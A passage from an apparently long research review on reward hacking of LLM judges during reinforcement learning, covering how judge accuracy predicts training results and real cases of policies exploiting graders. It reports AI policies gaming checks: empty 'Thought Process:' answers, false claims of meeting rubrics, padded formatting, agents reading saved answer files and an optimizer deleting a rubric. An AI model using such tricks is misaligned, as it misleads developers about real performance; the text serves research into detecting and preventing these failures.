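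Yue and Vance suggest checking for such patterns before training. A developer can collect the untrained policy's consistent answers, have the judge grade them, and count the rejections by question type. Most of these answers are correct, so the check needs no answer key. At the strictest setting, the counts predicted fairly well which types of question Llama would refuse, with a rank correlation of 0.65. At the more lenient setting, where the judges accepted as many answers as the key did, the correlation was only 0.14, partly because the policies refused too few answers to rank the types reliably.

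The check also depends on choosing the right categories. Questions about capitals had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds, at 18%, because most of those in the training set concerned familiar countries. The doubts about former states showed up only when the researchers counted those questions separately.

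## Whether a judge's test score predicts how training turns out

If judges fail differently as training rewards than as evaluators, a judge's test score should be a poor predictor of how well a policy trained on its grades turns out. Several groups have tested this by training a policy on each of several graders and comparing the results with the graders' test scores. Most of them studied learned reward models, and only one of the experiments below used prompted LLM judges.

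If a judge's test score only weakly predicts how training turns out, the reason could be that policies exploit errors the test missed, in which case the reward rises but the gold score doesn't rise with it. It could also be that some accurate judges give grades too coarse for a policy to learn much from, in which case both scores rise slowly. Only the first explanation supports the claim that judges fail faster as rewards.

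### Accuracy as a predictor

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, varying them by reversing different shares of the preference labels in the training data. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. The researchers then divided a policy's gain in gold score from training on the proxy by its gain from training on the gold standard. If the gold score rises by 3 points with the proxy and 4 with the gold standard, the ratio is 0.75.

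A proxy's accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation with the policy's result of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), run without a KL penalty. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 57% of the variation under best-of-n and 41% under PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

The quality of the answers in the test also mattered. The most predictive tests compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n, and the best answers with middling ones for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes harder and so moves the policy toward the best answers, where the proxy's errors matter most. This fits the argument that training changes which errors matter. However, all ten reward models came from the same base model and data, so the gold standard probably shared some of the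 proxy's biases.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured training results by human votes. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B with each of nine public reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, the policies' scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the untrained model scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below it, though by less than the margin of error.

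Accuracy on human preferences predicted these scores better than the other measures did, and the benchmark's overall correlation with them was 0.77. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine results, which makes it more likely that the best one looks good by chance. A less accurate reward model could still produce a better policy. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model picked the correct answer 63% of the time and the 7-billion one 60%, but the policy trained with the smaller one scored 31 points higher, enough to win about 54% of votes between the two policies.

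RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. The researchers had chosen mostly reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and a benchmark that separates good graders from bad ones may not be able to rank the good ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar limit for its own scores. They gave a rough signal among weak reward models, but every reward model scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about equally good policies under PPO. The reward model's origin mattered more, since high-scoring reward models often failed to help a policy that had started from a different model.

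Frick and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about exploitation during training because they used direct preference optimization, which does not grade the policy's new answers. They acknowledge that methods that grade new answers may be more prone to overoptimization.

### Measuring overoptimization across reward models

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to measure the failure itself. They took 14 public reward models for mathematics and had each one select from up to 1,024 answers per problem. They then fitted the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to the scores of the selected answers, once for the proxy's score, $g$, and once for the gold score, $f$. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

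$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the largest distance tested. A γ of zero means that the proxy's score and the gold score rise together. Kim and colleagues computed γ with another reward model as the gold standard and again with the answer key. Higher values went with worse policies, and γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the PPO results.

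Measuring γ takes over 500,000 model calls per reward model, so the researchers looked for a test that needed fewer calls and would predict it. They tried 16 designs, all based on the same 500 problems. For seven of them, the table shows the share of the variation in γ (measured with the answer key) that the test score explained for one of the two policies.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | What counts as success | Variation in γ explained |
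|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1, from an early GPT-4 | Correct one scores higher | 3% |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from an early GPT-4 | Correct one scores higher | 18% |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a randomly chosen model | Correct one scores higher | 82% |
| 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | Average over nine pairs | 41% |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from various models | Correct one beats all nine | 94% |
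| 3, from various models | 3, from various models | Every correct one beats every wrong one | 94% |
| 3, from various models | 3, from various models | Average over nine pairs | 89% |

The top row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section. The correct solutions were written by people and averaged 219 tokens, while the wrong ones were machine-written and averaged 407, so a reward model could often pick the right answer by length or style. Replacing both the human solutions and the single source of wrong answers removed most of that shortcut.

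So a test on fixed answers can predict a good deal, and RewardBench failed here partly because of how it was designed. This counts against the strong claim that nothing measured before training is informative. But γ comes from best-of-n, which also ranks a fixed set of answers, so a test that asks a reward model to pick one correct answer out of ten closely resembles what it predicts. Training results are harder to predict. One design that explained about 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation in the PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the PPO variation. Kim and colleagues take this as a warning against designing a benchmark only to match γ. But they had PPO results for ten reward models with one policy and nine with the other, too few to show that 74% and 83% really differ.

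A high γ can also mean either that the policy got worse or that it improved more slowly than its reward suggested. Suppose the proxy's curve is $x(1-0.1x)$. A gold curve of $x(1-0.3x)$ peaks and then loses a fifth of its gain by $n=1{,}024$, whereas a gold curve of $0.51x$ never falls, yet both give a γ of about 0.6.

### Accurate grades that teach slowly

A grader can rank every answer correctly and still train a model poorly. Suppose one grader scores four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another scores the same answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Both are equally accurate because they rank the answers in the same order. But the second grader's scores span a range a twentieth as wide, and their variance is 1/400 as large.

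Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the variance of the grades on a policy's likely answers the reward variance. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

$$t\ge c\cdot \operatorname{Var}^{-1/3},$$

where Var is the average reward variance at the start and $c$ depends on the model, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the size of the gain. Cutting the variance by a factor of 400 makes this minimum about 7.4 times as long. The bound applies to the gold score as well as the reward, because a policy that barely changes can't improve by any measure.

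They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a strong reward model as the gold standard. Five trained proxies ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. A sixth grader kept the gold standard's ranking but put the grades closer together, so its accuracy was 100% and its variance was lower than any proxy's. Training with this grader raised the gold score much more slowly than training with the less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the proxies raised the gold score more than training with the gold standard did.

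After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in the gold score, and accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is due in large part to the squeezed grader, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. They note that accuracy can correlate positively in other sets of reward models.

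The correlation was weak even without exploitation, so this result doesn't support the claim. Exploitation came later in the same setting. As training continued, the gold score under the proxies leveled off sooner than under the gold standard and could fall. A comparison after one pass therefore mostly measures how fast a model improves when trained on a grader, while a comparison at the end of a long run depends more on how the grader fails.

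Another experiment, with four public reward models, shows both causes. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in reward. The gold score did not rise as much, because the model's grades were inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking of reward models would have been right for every policy.

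It is less clear how far this applies to LLM judges used as rewards in GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's grades, which restores the differences between grades if a judge shrinks them all by the same factor. Dividing can't help when the judge gives every answer in a group the same grade, which happens easily with yes-or-no verdicts.

### Grading formats for LLM judges

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared ways of asking the same LLM judge for rubric grades. They trained two small Qwen policies on medical and science questions with GRPO, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The larger gpt-oss-120b graded the final policies. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts on answers collected during training with the combined verdicts of three stronger models.

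In one experiment, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. Yet by the researchers' measure, gpt-oss-20b was less accurate with ratings in all four settings. The researchers attribute the better policies to finer grades, since ratings reduced the share of answer pairs with tied rewards in every setting.

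The loss of accuracy may be partly an artifact of the scoring. A true-or-false verdict gets full credit when it matches the majority of the three models. A rating is compared with their average, so a 9 against an average of 9.7 gets 0.93, even though there is no disagreement about the answer. Many of the gains were also no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Coarse grades explain the other results less well. The table shows four format changes that made ties more common. In a uniform group, all eight answers got the same reward. The tie figures come from the first 80 steps of one run, and the last column gives average scores on held-out questions.

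| Policy, judge and field | Change in format | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, gpt-oss-20b, medicine | Critique before verdict → verdict only | 35% → 69% | 6% → 39% | 0.321 → 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | Critique before verdict → critique after verdict | 36% → 44% | 7% → 13% | 0.266 → 0.275 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | One criterion per call → all at once | 33% → 57% | 5% → 25% | 0.302 → 0.306 |
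| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | One criterion per call → all at once | 26% → 64% | 3% → 34% | 0.516 → 0.494 |

In the top row, uniform groups became six times as common and the policy did just as well. The remaining groups may have been enough for it to reach the same level by the end of the run. The policy did clearly worse only in the last row.

Judge accuracy predicted training results somewhat better in the comparison of critique formats. Asking for the verdict first and the critique afterward gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight. This format also made the judges more lenient than the critique-first format did, with more true positives and more false positives. A few extra false positives at this scale evidently didn't do much harm. Grading all criteria at once made the judges less accurate in seven of eight settings and produced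 a better policy in only six of 16.

Neither accuracy nor ties tracked the policies' gains throughout. Final scores can't reveal whether any of the judges was exploited.

### What the correlations leave open

LLM judges could fail faster as training rewards than as evaluators even if their test scores correlated perfectly with training results. Suppose three judges have test accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and the policies trained on them lose 5, 10 and 15 points on the gold standard. The test scores rank the judges perfectly, but every judge has failed as a reward. Wang's runs came close to this pattern. Judges with a higher AUC were fooled less, but all of them accepted more wrong answers late in training than at the start.

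The correlation can also be near zero when no judge has failed, if every policy improves by about the same amount. *RewardBench 2* found roughly this among its better reward models. Because a correlation describes differences between judges, it is only indirect evidence of what happens to one judge when its use changes from evaluation to training. Liu and colleagues made a more direct kind of comparison, in which the judge with the highest agreement of eight was among those the policies hacked.

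Public reward models also differ in size, base model and training data at the same time, so a correlation across them can't show which difference mattered. Wen, Razin and Zhang and their colleagues partly avoided this problem by building graders that differed in fewer ways. A single score at the end of a run also doesn't show how quickly the policy improved or declined, because a policy that peaked at step 20 and then fell back can finish with the same score as one that never changed.

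### Testing a judge before training on it

A better test for a judge that will be used as a reward would start by sampling several answers to each question from the policy about to be trained, because reward variance depends on the policy. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed labeling budget, a test predicted training results better when it used more answers per question rather than more questions. Sampling several answers also shows how often the judge gives all the answers to a question the same grade. If this is common, the likely problem is slow learning, and a finer grading scale might fix it.

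The test should count false positives separately from other errors and break them down by question difficulty. If a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones, about a fifth of the answers it accepts are wrong on questions the policy gets right half the time. On questions the policy gets right 5% of the time, 84% of the accepted answers are wrong, so training would mostly reinforce mistakes. A single accuracy figure for the whole test set would not show this difference. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's score in its weaker categories predicted the human votes better than its average score did, and they suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area.

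Some of the answers should come from policies already optimized against the judge. Best-of-n selection is a substitute that needs no training, but it may optimize too weakly. When Zhang and colleagues used two judges to select answers from frozen policies, the average gain grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with forty, with no sign of overoptimization. Selecting from forty answers corresponds to only 2.7 nats of KL divergence from the original policy. Answers from earlier policies trained against the same judge are a harder test, although they become less useful once a developer changes the judge to reject them.

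The most direct check is a short trial run in which a trusted grader also grades a small sample of the answers. Wang placed the onset of hacking at a false positive rate of about 45%. To detect a rise from 22% to 45%, 100 wrong answers from before the trial and 100 from its end would be enough, because the difference would be more than three times its standard error. If the policy is right half the time, finding those 200 wrong answers means checking about 400 answers by hand. As a control, the judge should also grade answers from a policy trained on a different judge.

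A 50-step trial would have reached the average onset in all 12 of Wang's pairs, but it would have been too short to catch the invented rules and self-praise that Liu and colleagues found. A developer would therefore need to repeat the false-positive count at intervals during the full run and read some of the answers that both the judge and the trusted grader accept.

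## Failures that came up in ordinary training and production

Researchers designed most of the experiments so far to study judge errors or reward hacking. Other groups have run into the problem while training a model or improving a prompt for some other purpose. Their reports have weaker controls, but nobody chose the judge, the task or the exploit to make the judge fail.

### A judge that accepted empty answers

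*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes the run mentioned earlier, in which nearly all of a policy's answers became just "Thought Process:" with no solution after it. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 30,000 questions, and the judge was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The judge received the question, the policy's answer and a correct reference answer, and only had to determine whether the two answers matched. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, the judge accepted about 90% of these empty answers.

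The policy went through the questions once and wrote four answers to each, so the collapse happened within 120,000 graded answers. A KL penalty of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse.

An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because on 500 normal answers the judge's agreement with human graders was 0.88 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content, some of them a single punctuation mark, for each of about 18,000 questions from five datasets. The last column of the table gives the highest acceptance rate for any one of these answers on any one dataset.

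| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | – | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added examples of empty answers | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

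GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people about equally well, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many empty answers.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept an empty answer, even when they can see the correct one, because they solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. On a dataset of general reasoning questions, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion one's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

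To build a more resistant judge, the researchers took the first sentence of GPT-4o-mini's solution to each of 20,000 questions and labeled it as a wrong answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones. Training on the ordinary examples alone had lowered the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, so the added ones mattered mostly for the worst cases.

The researchers tested this judge on a fixed list of strings and reported no new training run against it, so a policy might still find another exploit. They searched a collection of sentences for ones similar to three of the known strings and found new ones that GPT-4o accepted on up to half of GSM8K questions.

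### One hacked run in a sweep of sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports a failure that began much later in training. Su's group compared four mixtures of rewards for teaching four models when to decline a question. GPT-4o judged answers to factual questions by comparing them with reference answers. One of the 16 runs trained the small Qwen3-4B model only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Its judged accuracy stayed near 30% for about 400 steps, so a 300-step trial run would have shown nothing unusual. It then jumped to about 95% within a few hundred more steps. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions used only for evaluation, it jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

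The sudden improvement on questions outside the training set made the group suspicious. Su used a simple text match to check whether the answers contained the reference answer. On 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the policy's answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. Su doesn't explain why the 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. The judge accepted between 32% and 34% in each of five repeated gradings of the same answers, so it was making the same errors each time.

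The policy had started adding headers, bullet points, bold text and invented sections of "key context" to its answers. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Su then asked GPT-4o to add such formatting to answers from several models without changing their content, and had the judge grade them again. Scores for the models that had not hacked the judge rose by 7 to 13 points. The score of the policy that had hacked it fell by 4 points on HotpotQA, as expected if its formatting already suited the judge, but rose by 10 points on SimpleQA. When a different model did the reformatting, that policy's score fell on both benchmarks.

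This test may overstate the effect of formatting. GPT-4o can answer some of the questions correctly, so it could have corrected mistakes while rewriting. Su doesn't report a text match for the rewritten versions.

The group later replaced the judge's long prompt, which had worked examples and rules for special cases, with a five-line prompt that asks whether the answer means the same as the reference. Su reports no hacking in "many more" runs since then, but doesn't say whether those runs included the combination of model and data that had failed. Even the old prompt failed in only one of the 12 runs that used it (the other four trained only on mathematics). At that rate, 20 clean runs in a row would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The simpler prompt may be harder to exploit, or the models in the later runs may just not have found an exploit.

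### Answers that claimed to meet the rubric

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to prepare a policy for training on rubrics. In the baseline, a larger model that could see the rubric wrote sample answers, and the policy learned to imitate them. The policy then trained on grades from Qwen3-32B, which marked each criterion as met or not met.

On science questions, the baseline policy learned to claim that it had met the criteria. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for such claims. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy described the derivation instead of giving it, and claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric. The judge gave this answer full marks. A policy trained by another method wrote out the formulas and scored 0.648.

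The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers after telling it not to credit such claims. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. So this judge could recognize the exploit once its prompt described it. The gold-standard judge of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, kept accepting invented rules even after its prompt warned against them. The exploit also worked on an ordinary judge, whereas Wang and colleagues had to plant a preference for self-praise in CHERRL.

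The policy may have picked up the habit from the sample answers, because the model that wrote them had instructions to maximize the rubric score. When the researchers left out that instruction in another run, the policy learned a different exploit. It wrote outlines, and the judge gave them credit for content they didn't contain.

With the researchers' own method, the policy wrote its own answers in the preparation stage and learned to match the larger model's word probabilities on them. After the policy trained on the same judge's grades, only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. Both policies had the same judge, so the difference came from their preparation. This fits the earlier calculations, in which an exploit spreads sooner if the starting model already shows it.

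### Reports from AI companies

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a similar problem with answer length. The developers used a language model judge as the source of reward, and it favored long answers. Before training, they tried to correct this by varying the length and quality of the judge's own training examples, adding adversarial examples and changing its architecture. Despite these fixes and evaluation before training, the policy often still learned to pad its answers. The developers therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever the policy began to exploit the bias. This fits the claim that tests on existing answers can miss a failure that training exposes.

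OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder flaw that reached users. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company found the increase while investigating complaints about the model's overfamiliar tone, because a safety researcher who had noticed the goblins asked for a check on them too.

Months later, OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward for this personality tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit had also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part through the reuse of model-written answers as training data.

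OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. This case shows how training spreads a small bias in a reward, but OpenAI doesn't say whether an LLM judge supplied that reward.

### Optimizing a prompt instead of a model

A judge can also be exploited by search alone. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems for reviewing contracts and code in which one language model, the optimizer, repeatedly edits another model's prompt to raise its score, while the weights of both models stay fixed.

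In one case from Wahi's paper, a judge compared the model's explanations of contract defects with those of human reviewers. The judge gave too much weight to certain terms, and the optimizer edited the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding defects didn't change. The optimizer probably needed fewer attempts than blind trial and error would have, because it received a diagnosis of the cases the judge had marked as failures. Wahi's runs averaged about five rounds of edits, but the paper doesn't say how many this exploit took.

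Two of the other failures in the paper had nothing to do with the judge's opinions, so a better judge would not have prevented them. On a set of 47 contract cases, agents scored 100% by reading saved answer files, but only 68.1% without access to them. In the other failure, the optimizer deleted a code judge's rubric, and the judge's output became unreadable. The scoring program then substituted a default grade of 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the reference grades than the judge's own grades had been.

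Wahi limited several of these problems with fixed checks that no model can override. Running the agents without file access stopped the copying. Each test set includes a case that no honest analysis could pass, so a perfect score indicates cheating. A program rejects any edit that changes too much of the prompt, adds too many examples, tells the model to use tools or breaks the output format. If an accepted edit lowers the pass rate, the system reverses it.

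Over roughly 50 rounds, the checks rejected or reversed 13 edits or results:

- Six edits lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.
- Three told the model to read files or run commands.
- Two added too many examples.
- One replaced the rubric with a placeholder, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught this.
- In one case, an agent passed the impossible test case.

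None of the 13 is listed as the boilerplate exploit, and these checks would probably miss it. The boilerplate raised the pass rate, so the system would have kept the edit, and held-out cases graded by the same judge would have improved too. Wahi could tell the gain wasn't real because the grades had improved but precision in finding defects hadn't.

### Warning signs and missing cases

The first warning in Su's run was a sudden rise in the judge's grades, which was convincing because the policy had not trained on the SimpleQA questions. Other failures showed different signs. Zhao and colleagues noticed short answers and a growing KL divergence, MiniMax watched for long answers, and OpenAI learned of its problem from users and employees. In the rubric run, claims of compliance gradually became common. A developer who waited for a jump in reward could therefore miss several of these failures.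 Counting words, headings or stock phrases takes little effort and would have helped in most of them, but a developer has to compare the counts with those from the starting model, since both very short and very long answers can be exploits.

These cases show that judges fail in ordinary work, but not how often. Developers seldom write up runs without problems, and they can't write up failures they never noticed. Among these reports, only Su's sweep gives a usable count of comparable runs. Its one failure in 12 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%, and Su would probably not have published the count if all 12 runs had gone well.

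## Whether a stronger judge fixes the problem or delays it

In the comparisons so far, policies usually fooled stronger judges later or less often, but they still fooled most of the stronger judges. The 7-billion-parameter judge in Wang's runs lasted longest of his Qwen judges, but it still came to accept about half of the wrong answers. Policies may eventually learn to exploit any judge, or a strong enough judge may have so few flaws they can learn to exploit that an ordinary training run ends first.

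### The case for delay

As mentioned earlier, Kenton and colleagues expect strong, unchecked optimization to find the flaws in any fixed source of reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a theorem that points the same way. They compare a proxy with the true reward over a set of policies, and call the proxy hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

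$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where J is a policy's average reward. Moving from π to π′ would then raise the grade and lower the quality. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

The theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from it. A proxy for a non-trivial true reward is then unhackable only if it is trivial, giving every policy the same score, or equivalent to the true reward, putting all the policies in the same order. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered, because those policies also contain an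 open set.

A judge can fail this standard even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose a question has three possible answers with true qualities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the judge grades them 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a quality of 0.6 and a grade of 0.5. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst one 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both, so the judge scores the worse policy higher. To rule out every such reversal, the judge's grades would have to match true quality exactly, apart from the choice of zero point and unit, which no LLM judge is likely to achieve.

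However, the judge in this example is harmless. The policy with the highest grade always gives the best answer, so training to the end would produce the right result. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem doesn't cover how much quality a policy would lose, or how likely training is to move from the better policy to the worse one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's behavior counts as hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy is worse than the reference policy under the true reward. The judge in the example isn't hackable under this definition.

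The theorem may not strictly apply to language models either. A network with 8 billion weights can't adjust the probability of every possible long answer independently, so the policies it can represent contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of this kind allow unhackable proxies and others don't. They also prove that every finite set of policies that differ in behavior allows at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but a given LLM judge may not be such a proxy.

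A better argument that a stronger judge only delays the problem doesn't rely on a theorem. If the judge grades a worthless answer even slightly above the best honest one, the policy with the highest grade always gives the worthless answer. A stronger judge may overrate fewer worthless answers, but one per question is enough to cause this. With unlimited training, it doesn't matter how rare that answer was at the start.

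### The case for a fix

Training runs are finite, and a policy can't learn from an error that never appears in its rollouts. Suppose a judge accepts a trick that the starting model uses once in 10,000 answers. A stronger judge rejects this trick but accepts another that the starting model uses once in 100 million answers. The table is based on 1,024 answers per step.

| Starting frequency of the trick | KL divergence if every answer uses it | Average wait for first appearance |
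|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 10 steps |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 nats | 980 steps |
| 1 in 100 million | 18.4 nats | 98,000 steps |

Making the trick 10,000 times rarer adds only ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, to the divergence. If the trick earns 0.3 more than other answers, the KL penalty formula gives a tipping point of about 0.033 per nat for the common trick and 0.016 for the rare one. A developer therefore still needs at least half the penalty to hold off the rare trick. If both tricks spread at the 22% per step used earlier, the common one reaches half of all answers in 46 steps and the rare one in 92.

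The wait for the first appearance, by contrast, becomes 10,000 times as long. In a run of 1,200 steps, the rare trick has about a 1% chance of appearing. A stronger judge therefore helps a great deal against errors the policy hasn't made yet, but much less against errors in the first batch of answers, where there is no wait to lengthen. The first batches from Wang's policies already contained mistakes that the judges accepted, which helps explain why larger judges only postponed the hacking.

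Lyu and colleagues tested how the frequency of an exploit affects its timing. They define a pattern's exposure as

$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot p\cdot\text{FPR},$$

where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is thus the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step at the start. In their 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy always exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. The pattern with the highest FPR came first in only six.

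The step at which exploitation began was close to inversely proportional to exposure, so halving a judge's false positive rate on a pattern should roughly double the time to onset. In a 300-step run, a delay from step 20 to step 40 hardly matters, but a delay from step 200 to step 400 would put the onset after the end of training. Whether a stronger judge fixes the problem or delays it can therefore depend on when the developer stops training.

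In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took off within 300 steps. Before Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers (about one in 9,200) showed any of them. Even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded them fewer than 0.03 times per step. The unplanted run described earlier showed that a few appearances are not enough to start an exploit spreading, so the waits in the table may understate how much rarity protects against exploits.

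One newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, almost never accepted the test patterns. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other 12 strings. Its exposure was below 0.17 rewards per step even for a policy with planted patterns. At 0.17 per step, collecting the 234 to 804 rewards that preceded exploitation in the main runs would take about 1,400 to 4,700 steps, or fewer if the policy came to use the pattern more often. No training was run against this judge, and the test patterns don't include fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, the kind of error that Wang's policies amplified.

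A judge's general accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared a small judge with a version that another group had fine-tuned to check answers. Fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised how often the judge accepted a lone bracket from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

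### What weakens the protection

Rarity helps less as training grows. A developer who repeats the 1,200-step run about 80 times, with different settings or models, will have sampled 100 million answers. By then the 1-in-100-million trick has probably appeared once, but to spread, it would still have to be rewarded enough within a single run.

A trick can also become more common without any change in the judge, because p depends on the policy. Lyu and colleagues planted patterns in a small share of the fine-tuning examples. None spread at 0.3%, some did at 1.2%, and more did at 4%, though the trend narrowly missed statistical significance. They also cite work in which fine-tuning data with about 1% hacking examples was enough to bring the behavior back during reinforcement learning. A more capable policy could raise p on its own if it can infer what a grader is likely to accept.

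Harder questions may reduce the protection too. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploitation occurred only on problems that the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread, probably because the policy was already getting most of the reward from honest answers. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. If difficulty is the main explanation, developers who give better models harder questions also increase the reward those models can gain from exploits.

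A stronger judge also can't repair a rubric that omits what matters, as the padded answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs showed.

Blocking a known exploit often just leads the policy to another one. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one pattern in each. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and it exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), policies trained on realistic regulations also kept adapting after each exploit was closed. How long a patch delays exploitation depends on the next exploit. If that exploit's exposure had been a hundred times lower in Lyu and colleagues' runs,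 the policy might not have reached it before training ended.

### Several judges instead of one

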